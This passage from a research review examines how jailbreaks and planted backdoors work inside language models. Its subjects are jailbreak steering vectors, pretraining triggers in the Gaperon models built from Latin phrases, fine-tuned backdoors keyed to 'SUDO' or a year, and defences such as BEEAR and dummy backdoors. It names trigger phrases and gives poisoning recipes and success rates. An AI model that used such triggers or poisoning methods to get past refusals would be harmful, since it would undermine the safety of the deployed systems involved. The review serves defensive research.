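Prompts with the same kind of jailbreak formed clear clusters, even for the optimised suffixes, which differ from prompt to prompt and have no readable meaning. In the Vicuna models, jailbreaks with related content, such as the personas, also lay near one another. But every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Vectors for requests phrased as encyclopedia articles were somewhat less similar to the rest.

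To test whether the vectors transfer, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks of each kind, none of which they had used to make the vectors. They scaled all vectors to the same length and subtracted one at a time from the residual stream at every token. The ASR without steering was 100%, since they chose only successful jailbreaks. The table gives the average ASR with each vector subtracted, across all kinds of jailbreak, including the kind used to make that vector.

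| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Rules about writing style | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Amoral chatbot persona | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Evil confidant persona | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 1.9% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Encyclopedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
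| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Some pairs of vector and jailbreak type were weaker than the averages suggest, especially in MPT 7B. In that model, a second encyclopedia vector left 55% of the jailbreaks based on style rules working, and the evil confidant vector left 45% of one kind of encyclopedia jailbreak working. The random vector was less effective than it looks, because some of its apparent successes were broken replies. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests also produced harmful answers. In Vicuna 13B, the rate was between 34% and 83%, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector.

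One control in the detailed results weakens the case for a shared jailbreak mechanism. Translating requests into Italian jailbroke Qwen only 0.85% of the time. Yet subtracting the Italian vector cut the average success rate of the other jailbreaks to about 4%, compared with 61% for the random vector. A vector can therefore stop jailbreaks even when it comes from a change that rarely causes them. Translation may weaken refusal slightly, and scaling all the vectors to the same length would then have magnified that effect. The Italian vector was much less effective in Vicuna 13B, where the other jailbreaks still succeeded 36% of the time on average.

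Ball and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks work by making the model represent the prompt as less harmful. They built a harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites, then measured its cosine similarity with the activations at the end of the instruction. Effective jailbreaks substantially lowered this similarity in most of the models, most of all in Vicuna 13B, but the reduction was much smaller in MPT 7B.

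The size of the drop did not match how often a jailbreak succeeded. Hiding the request among other tasks and asking for poems tended to lower the signal most, but the poem jailbreak succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. The evil confidant persona succeeded 97% of the time in Qwen with a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues caution that their analysis is correlational and that lower perceived harm may not be the only way a jailbreak succeeds.

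Another reason for caution is that Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness vector from the tag that ends the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues later found mainly a refusal signal. A drop in measured harmfulness there might simply mean that the model is no longer about to refuse. Ball and colleagues knew this position was linked to refusal, so they repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole instruction. The pattern was similar but weaker in every model except MPT 7B.

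### Probes that fail on new kinds of jailbreak

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from Ball and colleagues. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts using methods included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

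Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful jailbreak methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing, for both linear and non-linear probes. Probes transferred consistently better on Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but add that universal features could still exist in a form their probes cannot capture.

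Kirch and colleagues disagree with Ball and colleagues less than it appears, because the two groups compared different things. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, so their vectors contain everything the jailbreak changes. Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed, which removes whatever all jailbreak prompts have in common. The remaining differences may include details of how each method fails, such as a disguise the model cannot decode.

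Low accuracy can also come from the threshold rather than the direction. Suppose a probe predicts success for any score above 0. If successful attempts with a new method score 3 and failed ones score 1, the probe classifies them all as successes and is 50% accurate on a balanced set, but its AUROC is still perfect. For some models, there were also few successes to train on. In Llama-3.2-3B, even the best attack worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300.

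A detector with no access to a model's activations can fail in a similar way. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a text classifier on some kinds of jailbreak and tested it on others. The classifier was nearly perfect on kinds similar to those in its training data and worst on appeals to ethics, the kind least similar in meaning to the rest. Failed transfer may therefore show only that the prompts look different.

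### A shared route or a shared end state

A shared end state is enough to explain most of what Ball and colleagues found. The jailbreaks could share only a drop in refusal, just as the two triggers in the earlier example share only their French output. If the shared drop in refusal is as large as the part specific to each jailbreak, the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues measured. Subtracting any jailbreak vector in effect adds some of the refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding enough of it makes a model refuse almost anything.

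Two further tests could rule this explanation out. The first is to remove the refusal direction from every jailbreak vector and repeat the comparison. If the cosine similarities and steering effects remained, the jailbreaks would share something besides lower refusal. The second is to subtract the vectors while the model answers harmless requests. If subtracting them merely adds refusal, the model should refuse those requests too.

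Transfer between topics is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than transfer between kinds of jailbreak. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), directions from one category of harm, such as violence, protected a vision-language model against jailbreaks in four other categories. This shows that the jailbreak effect does not depend much on the topic of the request, but it does not show whether different attack methods work through the same mechanism.

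The best support for a partly shared mechanism comes from attention heads. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that jailbreaks suppress particular heads in early layers while safety-related heads in the middle layers stay active. The tokens of the attack template drove this suppression, and suppressing just a few of the early heads was enough to produce jailbreak-like behaviour on requests the model would normally refuse. The optimised suffix in Qwen 1.8B had a similar effect, in that it also drew attention away from the request. If many kinds of jailbreak suppress the same heads, they share part of a mechanism as well as an outcome.

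Overall, though, the evidence suggests that these jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. Persona and prefill jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place but keep it from causing a refusal, whereas the code jailbreak prevents much of that signal from forming, perhaps only because the model fails to recognise a disguised request. The jailbreaks may not even lead to the same internal state, since the refusal direction was active under the rewriting jailbreak.

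Jailbreaks also change outputs in different ways. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) examined how nine attacks change the way replies begin in Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 3. It sorted risky openings into three groups: those that were already risky without the attack, those that became risky only in the attacked context, and those that had not been among the likely candidates before the attack. In Qwen 3.8, 57% of risky openings fell into the second group. In Gemma 3, the three groups made up 19%, 38% and 43%, respectively. These figures pool all nine attacks and describe outputs rather than causes, so they cannot show which attack works in which way.

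*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) used path patching, a form of activation patching, to study a jailbreak that exploits the model's tendency to continue a text. This involved copying the activations of single attention heads from a jailbroken run into one that would end in refusal. Repeating this for several kinds of jailbreak in the same model, and checking whether the same heads matter for each, would directly test whether they share an internal route.

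## Language-switching triggers planted during pretraining

Researchers tracing a planted trigger know in advance which words in the prompt matter, which they don't when tracing a jailbreak. The most detailed tracing so far is of two Latin phrases that make the Gaperon language models switch from English to French or German. Three studies from 2026 suggest that both phrases act through components that the models also use for ordinary French and German. The signal may take a separate route to those components, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the two triggers seem to share part of that route.

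### Two triggers in one model

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which later studies call 1B, 8B and 24B. The team at Inria, a French research institute, planted language-switching triggers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An attacker could do something similar by publishing text on websites that end up in training data.

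The team inserted a three-word trigger partway through English texts, then continued each text in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" or in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". They made 25,600 of these poisoned texts for each language, and each text appeared only once in each model's 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training data. In the 8B model, where about one training token in four million belonged to a trigger, the French trigger worked on 98.9% of new English documents and the German trigger on 98.3%. The rates were 91.2% and 89.6% in the smallest model and 99.3% and 99.0% in the largest.

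A change of language is easier to study than insecure code because researchers can measure it on a continuous scale. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit. Kulumba and colleagues took the average logit of a set of typical French tokens and subtracted the average for typical English tokens, so a higher difference means a stronger lean toward French. In the 8B model, the median difference was about −0.7 for plain English prompts and +5.5 with the French trigger.

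The model also writes French after French text or when asked, so researchers can check whether a trigger uses the same mechanism as these ordinary cases. Another drawback of studying harmful triggers is that training on them can worsen a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent, which would make it hard to tell the trigger's mechanism from the general damage.

### Heads that triggers share with ordinary language

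Théo Lasnier and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for attention heads that respond to the triggers in all three models. As a control, they wrote ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and computed

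Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If the replacement raises the probability of y from 1% to 2%, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The ten heads with the highest Δ are the "trigger heads". Because the control also contains odd Latin words, a head that merely reacts to odd text should not score highly.

The researchers then repeated the procedure without a trigger. The opening passage was in French in one run and in English in the other, and the continuation was in French in both. The ten highest-scoring heads are the "language heads" for French. The researchers found language heads for German, Italian and Spanish in the same way.

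They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten with x heads in common, it is

J = x / (20 − x).

An index of 0.18 therefore means 3 shared heads, 0.33 means 5 and 0.43 means 6. In the 8B model, the French trigger shared 5 of its 10 heads with ordinary French, and the German trigger shared 6 with ordinary German. Across the three models, each trigger shared between 3 and 6 heads with its language. The two triggers shared 3 heads with each other in the 1B model, 5 in the 8B and 6 in the 24B.

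These overlaps are far above chance. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 10 × 10 / 1,024, or 0.1 heads on average. But chance is an easy baseline to beat here, because both procedures rank heads by how much they raise the probability of the same French word. A head that promotes French words directly should appear on both lists, however the model recognised the trigger. The three heads that most clearly stood out on both French lists were in layers 27 and 30, near the last layer, 31. This overlap is therefore expected if the triggers share the production step with ordinary French.

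Ordinary Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, rely on many of the same heads as French and German. These heads seem to handle output language in general, so any trigger that changes the language would need them. This probably explains much of the overlap between the two triggers.

The same head can produce different outputs for different inputs. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average outputs. In the 8B model, the outputs after the French trigger and after ordinary French text had a cosine similarity of 0.37. Across all models and both languages, the similarity between trigger and ordinary text in the same language was mostly between 0.37 and 0.80, with one exception of 0.13 for French in the 1B model. Between French and German, the similarity was much closer to zero. The head's output is therefore roughly the same for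 a trigger as for ordinary text in that language, but differs between languages.

The researchers also used the same layer-by-layer approach to find where the model recognises the trigger. Information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one gathers at the trigger's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, and by 12.5% in the 8B model. The only exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, where the information first gathered at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

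The ablation test is the weakest part of the study. The researchers deleted the heads common to a trigger and its language, then measured the model's perplexity on the continuation, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For German, perplexity rose more than it did after deleting random heads, with and without the trigger. For French, the deletion had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have spare pathways for it. This is plausible, but it means the shared heads are not necessary for the French trigger in the two larger models. The claim that the trigger "hijacks" existing heads is better supported for German than for French.

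### Following the French signal through the network

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They dropped the German trigger because its results were too noisy. They attribute the noise to the model's limited German, since less than 1% of the training text was in that language.

They first tested what counts as the trigger. The phrase has three words and nine tokens. Four of the five other word orders still produced French at least 96% of the time, while the fifth, a full reversal, lowered the rate to 70%. Shuffling the tokens across words left only 12% of prompts favouring French over English. The trigger therefore requires each word to be intact, but the order of the words matters fairly little.

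This fits the activation patching results from the early layers. The researchers corrupted the trigger and restored the original activation at its last token, one layer at a time. The recovered share of the French preference rose smoothly, mostly over layers 3 to 7. No single head in these layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. With shuffled tokens, every head's contribution was close to zero. The recogniser is spread over many heads, perhaps with different heads assembling different words and adding the results together. Addition doesn't depend on order, which would explain why the word order matters so little.

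The layer where the signal seems to form depends on how researchers corrupt the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, restoring layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect, compared with 47% when they used common English words. Noise also disrupts the heads in the next few layers, so they cannot complete the computation even when the signal from layer 3 is restored. This may explain why Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake triggers, concluded that the signal forms slightly earlier in the same model.

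From layer 8 to layer 30, the researchers found hardly any component that added to the signal, with the possible exception of attention in layer 17. Corrupting the activation at the trigger's last token still stopped the switch at every layer, and using common English words as the corruption removed about 95% of the French preference. This is bound to happen in the last few layers, because the model predicts the next token from that position alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could in principle have read the trigger again and rebuilt the signal.

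Another test suggests that some heads do attend to the trigger again. When the researchers blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in late layers only, the model still switched languages. As they extended the block back towards layer 17, the switch gradually weakened. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 alone recovered about 22% of the effect, although this varied widely between prompts. Further experiments did not establish what the layer does. One of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both triggers is also in layer 17.

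The study claims that the signal is orthogonal to the model's representation of ordinary French. Its evidence is that the language probes identified ordinary French text at every layer but missed the signal for most of the second half of the network.

Kulumba and colleagues' own results give a reason to doubt the geometry. They tried to confirm it by computing a natural French direction at each layer, as the average difference between French sentences and their English equivalents. The 30 sentence pairs gave consistent directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seemed most hidden, the directions varied so much that their average meant little, so the signal can't meaningfully be described as at right angles to natural French there.

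The probes have another weakness. The researchers trained them on complete French and English sentences, in which the language the model has just read is also the language it is about to write. In a triggered prompt, the model has read English but is about to write French, so a probe that detects the input language would correctly classify the prompt as English. Training the probes on requests to translate English into French would be a fairer test, because the input and output languages also differ there. If those probes also missed the trigger's signal, the evidence for a separate route would be much stronger.

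Restoring only the last MLP's output recovered about 62% of the French preference, nearly three times as much as restoring any other component. The result barely changed when the researchers corrupted the trigger with common words instead of noise. The language probes also begin to classify the signal as French at this point in the network, so the last MLP appears to turn a trigger-specific signal into the same state that ordinary French produces.

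### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

Patching whole layers shows where the signal is but not what it consists of. Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to break the signal into features in the 1B and 8B models, then tested whether each feature detects the trigger and whether it controls the language switch.

To find detectors, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. They scored each feature by its precision P, the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and its recall R, the share of triggered prompts that activate it. The F1 score combines the two:

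F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One feature in the 8B model was active on every triggered prompt, but about half of its activations came from other text. Its recall was 1 and its precision 0.487, for an F1 score of 0.655 out of a possible 1.

A detector counts as a causal handle only if it also passes one of two intervention tests. In the ablation test, the researchers set the best detectors in an SAE to zero and measured how much less often triggered prompts led to French or German. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations on English prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched language. Replacing the activations with the SAE's approximation can itself break the trigger, so they counted an ablation only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language with the approximation in place and no detectors zeroed.

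The table gives results for layer 15, about halfway through the 8B model. Each figure is the best from four SAEs, so figures in the same row may come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Switches after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
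| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every location contains an almost perfect detector of the trigger, but only the residual stream offers any control over the language switch. The attention and MLP outputs contain only what layer 15 adds, while the residual stream also holds everything that earlier layers have added, so deleting the trigger's trace from one layer's output leaves the rest of the signal in place. Kulumba and colleagues found that layer 15 adds nothing to the French signal, so its attention and MLP features probably respond to a signal that is already there.

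In layer 31, at the end of the network, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them. Steering with it and the other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time, and deleting them did not reduce the switching. These features seem to detect that the model is about to write French, whatever the reason, rather than cause it to.

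Deleting features stopped the German trigger completely, yet adding them to plain prompts never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is too weakly established in these models for one feature to produce it. But in SAEs they trained on text without triggers, a single German feature made plain prompts continue in German 93% of the time. One direction can therefore push the model into German, though the directions that best detect the German trigger do not. A simpler explanation is that those directions represent something other than the choice of German.

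The researchers listed the features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for the French trigger and for the German trigger. In the 1B model, the two lists had no features in common in any of the 10 layers the researchers could compare. In the 8B model, they had at least one in common in 13 of 27 layers, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37.

In the layer 15 SAE that gave the best French results, the top detector for both triggers was the same feature, number 11,807, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It could score this high on both because the comparison text for each language did not include the other language's trigger. Deleting the best detectors in this SAE reduced triggered French from 82% to 3% and triggered German from 92% to zero. Since the feature is active for both triggers, its presence alone cannot determine which language the model uses. It might represent "switch language", while another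 part of the signal sets whether the output is French or German.

Feature 11,807 might also just represent "three Latin words at the end of an English text". Unlike Lasnier and colleagues, Antoun and colleagues did not include fake triggers among their controls. If the feature were equally active after a fake trigger, it would be detecting odd Latin rather than acting as a shared switch. The ablation results make that less likely but don't rule it out, since both backdoors could rely on recognising Latin phrases as an early step.

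### Hijack or detour

Two of these studies mostly looked at different stages of the model's processing, which may explain why their titles seem to contradict each other. In one title, triggers hijack the model's language circuits, and in the other they take a detour around them. The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are mainly in the upper layers, where the model prepares its output. The signal that the language probes missed is in the middle layers and turns into ordinary French only at the end. A trigger could easily take its own route through the middle layers and then use the ordinary language circuits to write French.

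The last MLP may also explain why deleting the shared heads had so little effect on French output. Lasnier and colleagues ranked only heads. If the MLP is mainly responsible for turning the signal into French, those heads contribute little, and the result can be explained without assuming that other pathways compensated for their loss.

The reuse of output machinery is the best-supported finding, though also the least surprising. The evidence for a separate route through the middle layers is weaker because of the problems with the probes. Antoun and colleagues provide some independent support for this route, because their detectors are active after triggers but rarely on translation requests that also lead to French output. That comparison doesn't show whether the detectors respond to the Latin words or to a state that the words produce.

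The common features support the idea that the two triggers share mechanisms before the output stage. A different kind of experiment also supports it, as Bouger and colleagues found that training the 8B model to ignore either trigger also disabled the other. The sharing of both heads and features increases with model size, but this trend is weak evidence because the triggers work least well in the smallest model, where the German results are also hardest to interpret.

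A direct test of the shared switch would be to copy the activation of feature 11,807 from a prompt with the French trigger into one with the German trigger. If the model still wrote German, the feature would be common to both backdoors and something else would determine the language. If it wrote French, the feature's strength would determine the language.

All three studies come from overlapping teams at the same institute and use the same models. Antoun and colleagues tried to extend the work to Apertus, another open model. Its training data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to teach it to answer in German. The trigger did not work reliably, so there was no mechanism to study.

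### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Most attackers would find it easier to poison a short round of fine-tuning than months of pretraining. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors planted through fine-tuning in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. One backdoor made the model mislabel news articles surrounded by lines of Shakespeare. Another made it refuse every request that began with "Current year: 2024", and a third made it answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

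As in Gaperon, the trigger was easy to detect. Probes separated triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its average on triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the backdoored answer became. They then deleted the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, and ran triggered prompts. The table shows the ASR before and after the deletion.

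| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled news | 100% → 10% | 92% → 31% |
| Fixed refusal | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% |
| Harmful answers | 76% → 4% | 79% → 54% |

Yu and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of over 90% from deleting about 3% of heads, but that is true of only two of the six cases. The fixed refusal largely survived in both models. They also do not compare this with deleting 32 random heads, so some of the reduction might come from general damage to the model.

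Their other intervention worked better. They summed the average outputs of the same 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", then added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer and position. In Llama, subtracting the vector reduced harmful answers to triggered requests from 76% to 0.4%, and adding it to requests without the trigger raised harmful answers from zero to 85%. Vectors made from random heads had little effect. In Qwen, subtracting the vector stopped the mislabelling entirely but reduced harmful answers only from 79% to 56%. These results are for the best layer in each case. The vector worked in early and middle layers and did almost nothing after layer 27. Similarly, Antoun and colleagues found that features in the last layer of Gaperon could not control the switch.

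This suggests that in both kinds of backdoor, a signal in the residual stream controls the behaviour before the model starts its output. It doesn't show whether different fine-tuned backdoors share the same signal, because Yu and colleagues put each backdoor in a separate copy of the model and did not try one backdoor's vector on another. They also did not compare the attention heads they identified with those the model uses for ordinary refusals or classification, which would match the comparison with ordinary French.

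*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, makes the stronger claim that the backdoor it studied is a specialised circuit, separate from the model's normal abilities. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse every request beginning with "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and the researchers trained a mask to find the neurons behind it. Deleting 0.42% of neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests fell by less than two percentage points.

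That result is compatible with the reuse found in Gaperon, because deleting whatever recognises the trigger is enough to disable a backdoor, even if the rest of its circuit is shared with ordinary behaviour. Training the mask also penalised any overlap between the backdoor circuit and the rest of the model, so it favoured a separate set of neurons. Mathematics scores cannot show whether this backdoor reused the mechanism behind ordinary refusals, so a more relevant check would be to test whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests.

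### What a harmless behaviour leaves open

If a model shares mechanisms between any backdoors, it should share them between the two Gaperon triggers, because both consist of three Latin words, the same team planted them in the same way, and both change the language of the output. The sharing between the French and German triggers is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would share mechanisms between different kinds of triggers, such as a Latin phrase and a date, or between backdoors with different effects, such as switching language and lying.

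The position of the trigger may also have affected the results. In the tracing experiments, the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, so the model predicts its first French word from the trigger's last token. Because the signal doesn't have to move between positions, it will seem to pass through a single one. In the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code, the year came before the coding question, and the model had to combine the two. That kind of backdoor has to carry information across many tokens or look it up again later, so there might be no single position where corruption would disable it.

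The largest gap in these studies concerns behaviour that training has suppressed. The Gaperon models are base models without safety training, and nothing in them suppresses writing in French. A trigger for harmful answers in a chat model has to overcome refusal as well as produce the answer. It might prevent the refusal signal from forming, as some jailbreaks do, or use a new component that bypasses refusal. The "SUDO" backdoor is the closest example in this group of studies. One could test which mechanism it uses by measuring the refusal direction with and without the trigger, as Arditi and colleagues did for their jailbreak suffix.

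## Word, style and syntax triggers with the same goal

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued in *BEEAR* that a backdoor trigger shifts a model's activations by a "relatively uniform drift", whatever the trigger looks like and whatever behaviour follows. Later experiments support a narrower claim, that triggers with the same goal change the activations in similar ways, even if they are as different as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style. Training a model to ignore one such trigger largely disables the other. When the goals differ, the same training works much less well. Some other defences do carry over between behaviours, but perhaps not because the backdoors originally shared a mechanism.

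### A drift within each model

Zeng and colleagues examined six backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Five answered harmful requests after triggers such as "SUDO" or a three-word Latin phrase, and the sixth wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers plotted each model's activations at layer 9 of 32 along their principal components. In every plot, adding the trigger moved the prompts' activations in roughly the same direction.

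This shows that one trigger affects different prompts in a similar way. As with the sleeper agent probes, it doesn't show that different triggers have similar effects, because each model had only one backdoor and was plotted on its own axes.

The defence built on this idea, also called BEEAR, alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation δ that makes the model begin its replies to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of a refusal. The method adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9 and minimises the average over harmful requests x of

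L("Sure" | x, δ) − L(refusal | x, δ),

where L is a loss that is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The second step keeps δ fixed and trains the weights to refuse anyway, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful.

The defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 10% in eight backdoored models. For example, the ASR fell from 83% to 4% with the Latin phrase at the end of the request. The code model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the defence and on none afterwards.

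But the search for δ never uses a trigger, and it would probably succeed in a model with no backdoor, since removing the refusal direction is enough to make ordinary chat models comply. The results therefore show that making refusal harder to disturb protects against these backdoors, but they don't show that the backdoors resemble one another. The code model's result doesn't show this either, because the defenders trained against 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the defender's idea of unwanted behaviour is far from the attacker's, which is hard to explain if the drift is the same for every behaviour.

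### Comparing triggers inside one model

Iwahana and colleagues planted two backdoors in the same model and compared them. They used three types of trigger, with two examples of each. The word triggers were "BadMagic" and a long random string, inserted at a random place in the request. For the style triggers, a small language model rewrote the request in the style of the Bible or of Shakespeare. For the syntax triggers, GPT-4o rewrote it to fit a grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a main clause. Every backdoor had the same goal of making the model answer harmful requests.

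Their measure is the trigger-activated change. For trigger t and layer ℓ, it is

TAC(t, ℓ) = average over requests x of [h(x with t, ℓ) − h(x, ℓ)],

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. If adding a trigger moves one request from (1, 2) to (4, 3) and another from (0, 1) to (3, 1), the changes are (3, 1) and (3, 0), and their average is (3, 0.5). Averaging over 50 requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them.

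In early layers, the cosine similarity between the changes caused by two triggers varied a lot from pair to pair. From the middle layers onwards, it was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a style.

One would expect this pattern if the model recognises each trigger separately and then processes the results in a similar way. However, measuring at this position favours a high similarity. The prompt format ends with a label that introduces the reply, and at a similar position Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal, which any two triggers with this goal should affect in the same way. The comparison also lacks a harmless nonsense word as a control for odd text.

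### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A high cosine similarity is of little use to a defender unless it predicts what happens when one backdoor is removed. Iwahana and colleagues tested this with a "dummy" backdoor whose trigger the defender chooses. When the defender receives a model that someone else has trained, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 plain harmful requests paired with refusals. This plants the dummy backdoor.
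2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. This removes the dummy.
3. Measure the ASR of the hidden trigger, which appeared in neither round of training.

The table gives the hidden backdoor's ASR in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after this procedure and after two alternatives. Plain safety fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger.

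| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Plain safety fine-tuning | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run on 99 requests, so one percentage point is about one request. The scoring counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is confused. These limits make small differences unreliable, but they are hardly a reason to dismiss the gap between 58 successful attacks and 7. The comparison with BEEAR is less reliable, because BEEAR's performance depends on settings that Iwahana and colleagues took from work on other models. In their run against the random string, BEEAR also badly damaged the model, lowering its helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

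The dummy backdoor had similar success in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. When the researchers planted the dummy and the hidden backdoor in the same training run, it also worked in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and against three hidden backdoors at once. Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly after the defence, from 5.2 to 5.4 in the model with the style backdoor. This may be weak evidence that the defence itself improves helpfulness, since *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows that such gains in image models can reflect a poor starting point.

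### What the dummy shares with the hidden backdoor

Before the dummy was planted, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already answered 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of plain ones. The recogniser for one nonsense string therefore responded to some extent to another. Adding "BadMagic" had much less effect on the models with other types of backdoor, raising the rate from 2% to 9% in the Shakespeare model and from 3% to 5% in the syntax model.

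"BadMagic" hardly triggered the style backdoor, yet planting and then removing a "BadMagic" backdoor reduced the style backdoor's attack success rate from 93% to 7%. The two backdoors therefore probably shared something other than how the model recognizes their triggers. This result is better evidence of where the sharing occurs than the cosine similarities, because it measures the model's behavior.

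The style results have a separate problem, because the Bible style gets past refusal even in models that have not been trained to respond to it. Iwahana and colleagues repeated the experiment with this style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, requests in the style got past refusal 72% to 86% of the time in all the backdoored models, including those with a backdoor for a random string or a syntactic template. The rewriting must defeat refusal without a learned trigger, either because an archaic style works as a jailbreak or because the small language model garbles the request until there is nothing left to refuse.

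The same may be true of the Shakespearean style. If it is, part of the 93% was not due to a backdoor, and the defence fixed an ordinary weakness in the model's refusals as well as removing the backdoor. Testing Shakespearean requests on a model without a backdoor would show how large that part is. The syntax results are less affected by this problem, although one template also got past refusal 30% of the time in the Llama model that had only the random-string backdoor.

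It is also unclear whether the dummy procedure needs its first step, planting a backdoor. The comparison with plain safety fine-tuning doesn't settle this, because that method both skips the step and uses training requests without an odd word. Perhaps training the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" would be enough. This seems unlikely for the style backdoor, because the model already refused about nine in ten of those requests and had little left to learn from them, but it is quite plausible for the Bible dummy.

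### The same output or the same mechanism

Iwahana and colleagues recognized that similar outputs might explain the similar activations, so they ran two controls. Both used a Llama model that had learned the "BadMagic" and random-string triggers in a single training run.

For the first control, they looked for harmful requests that got different replies under the two triggers. They measured the similarity of the replies with a separate model that turns text into vectors, and only 4 of 99 requests scored below the cutoff of 0.65. The two triggers still caused very similar activation changes on these four in the middle and later layers.

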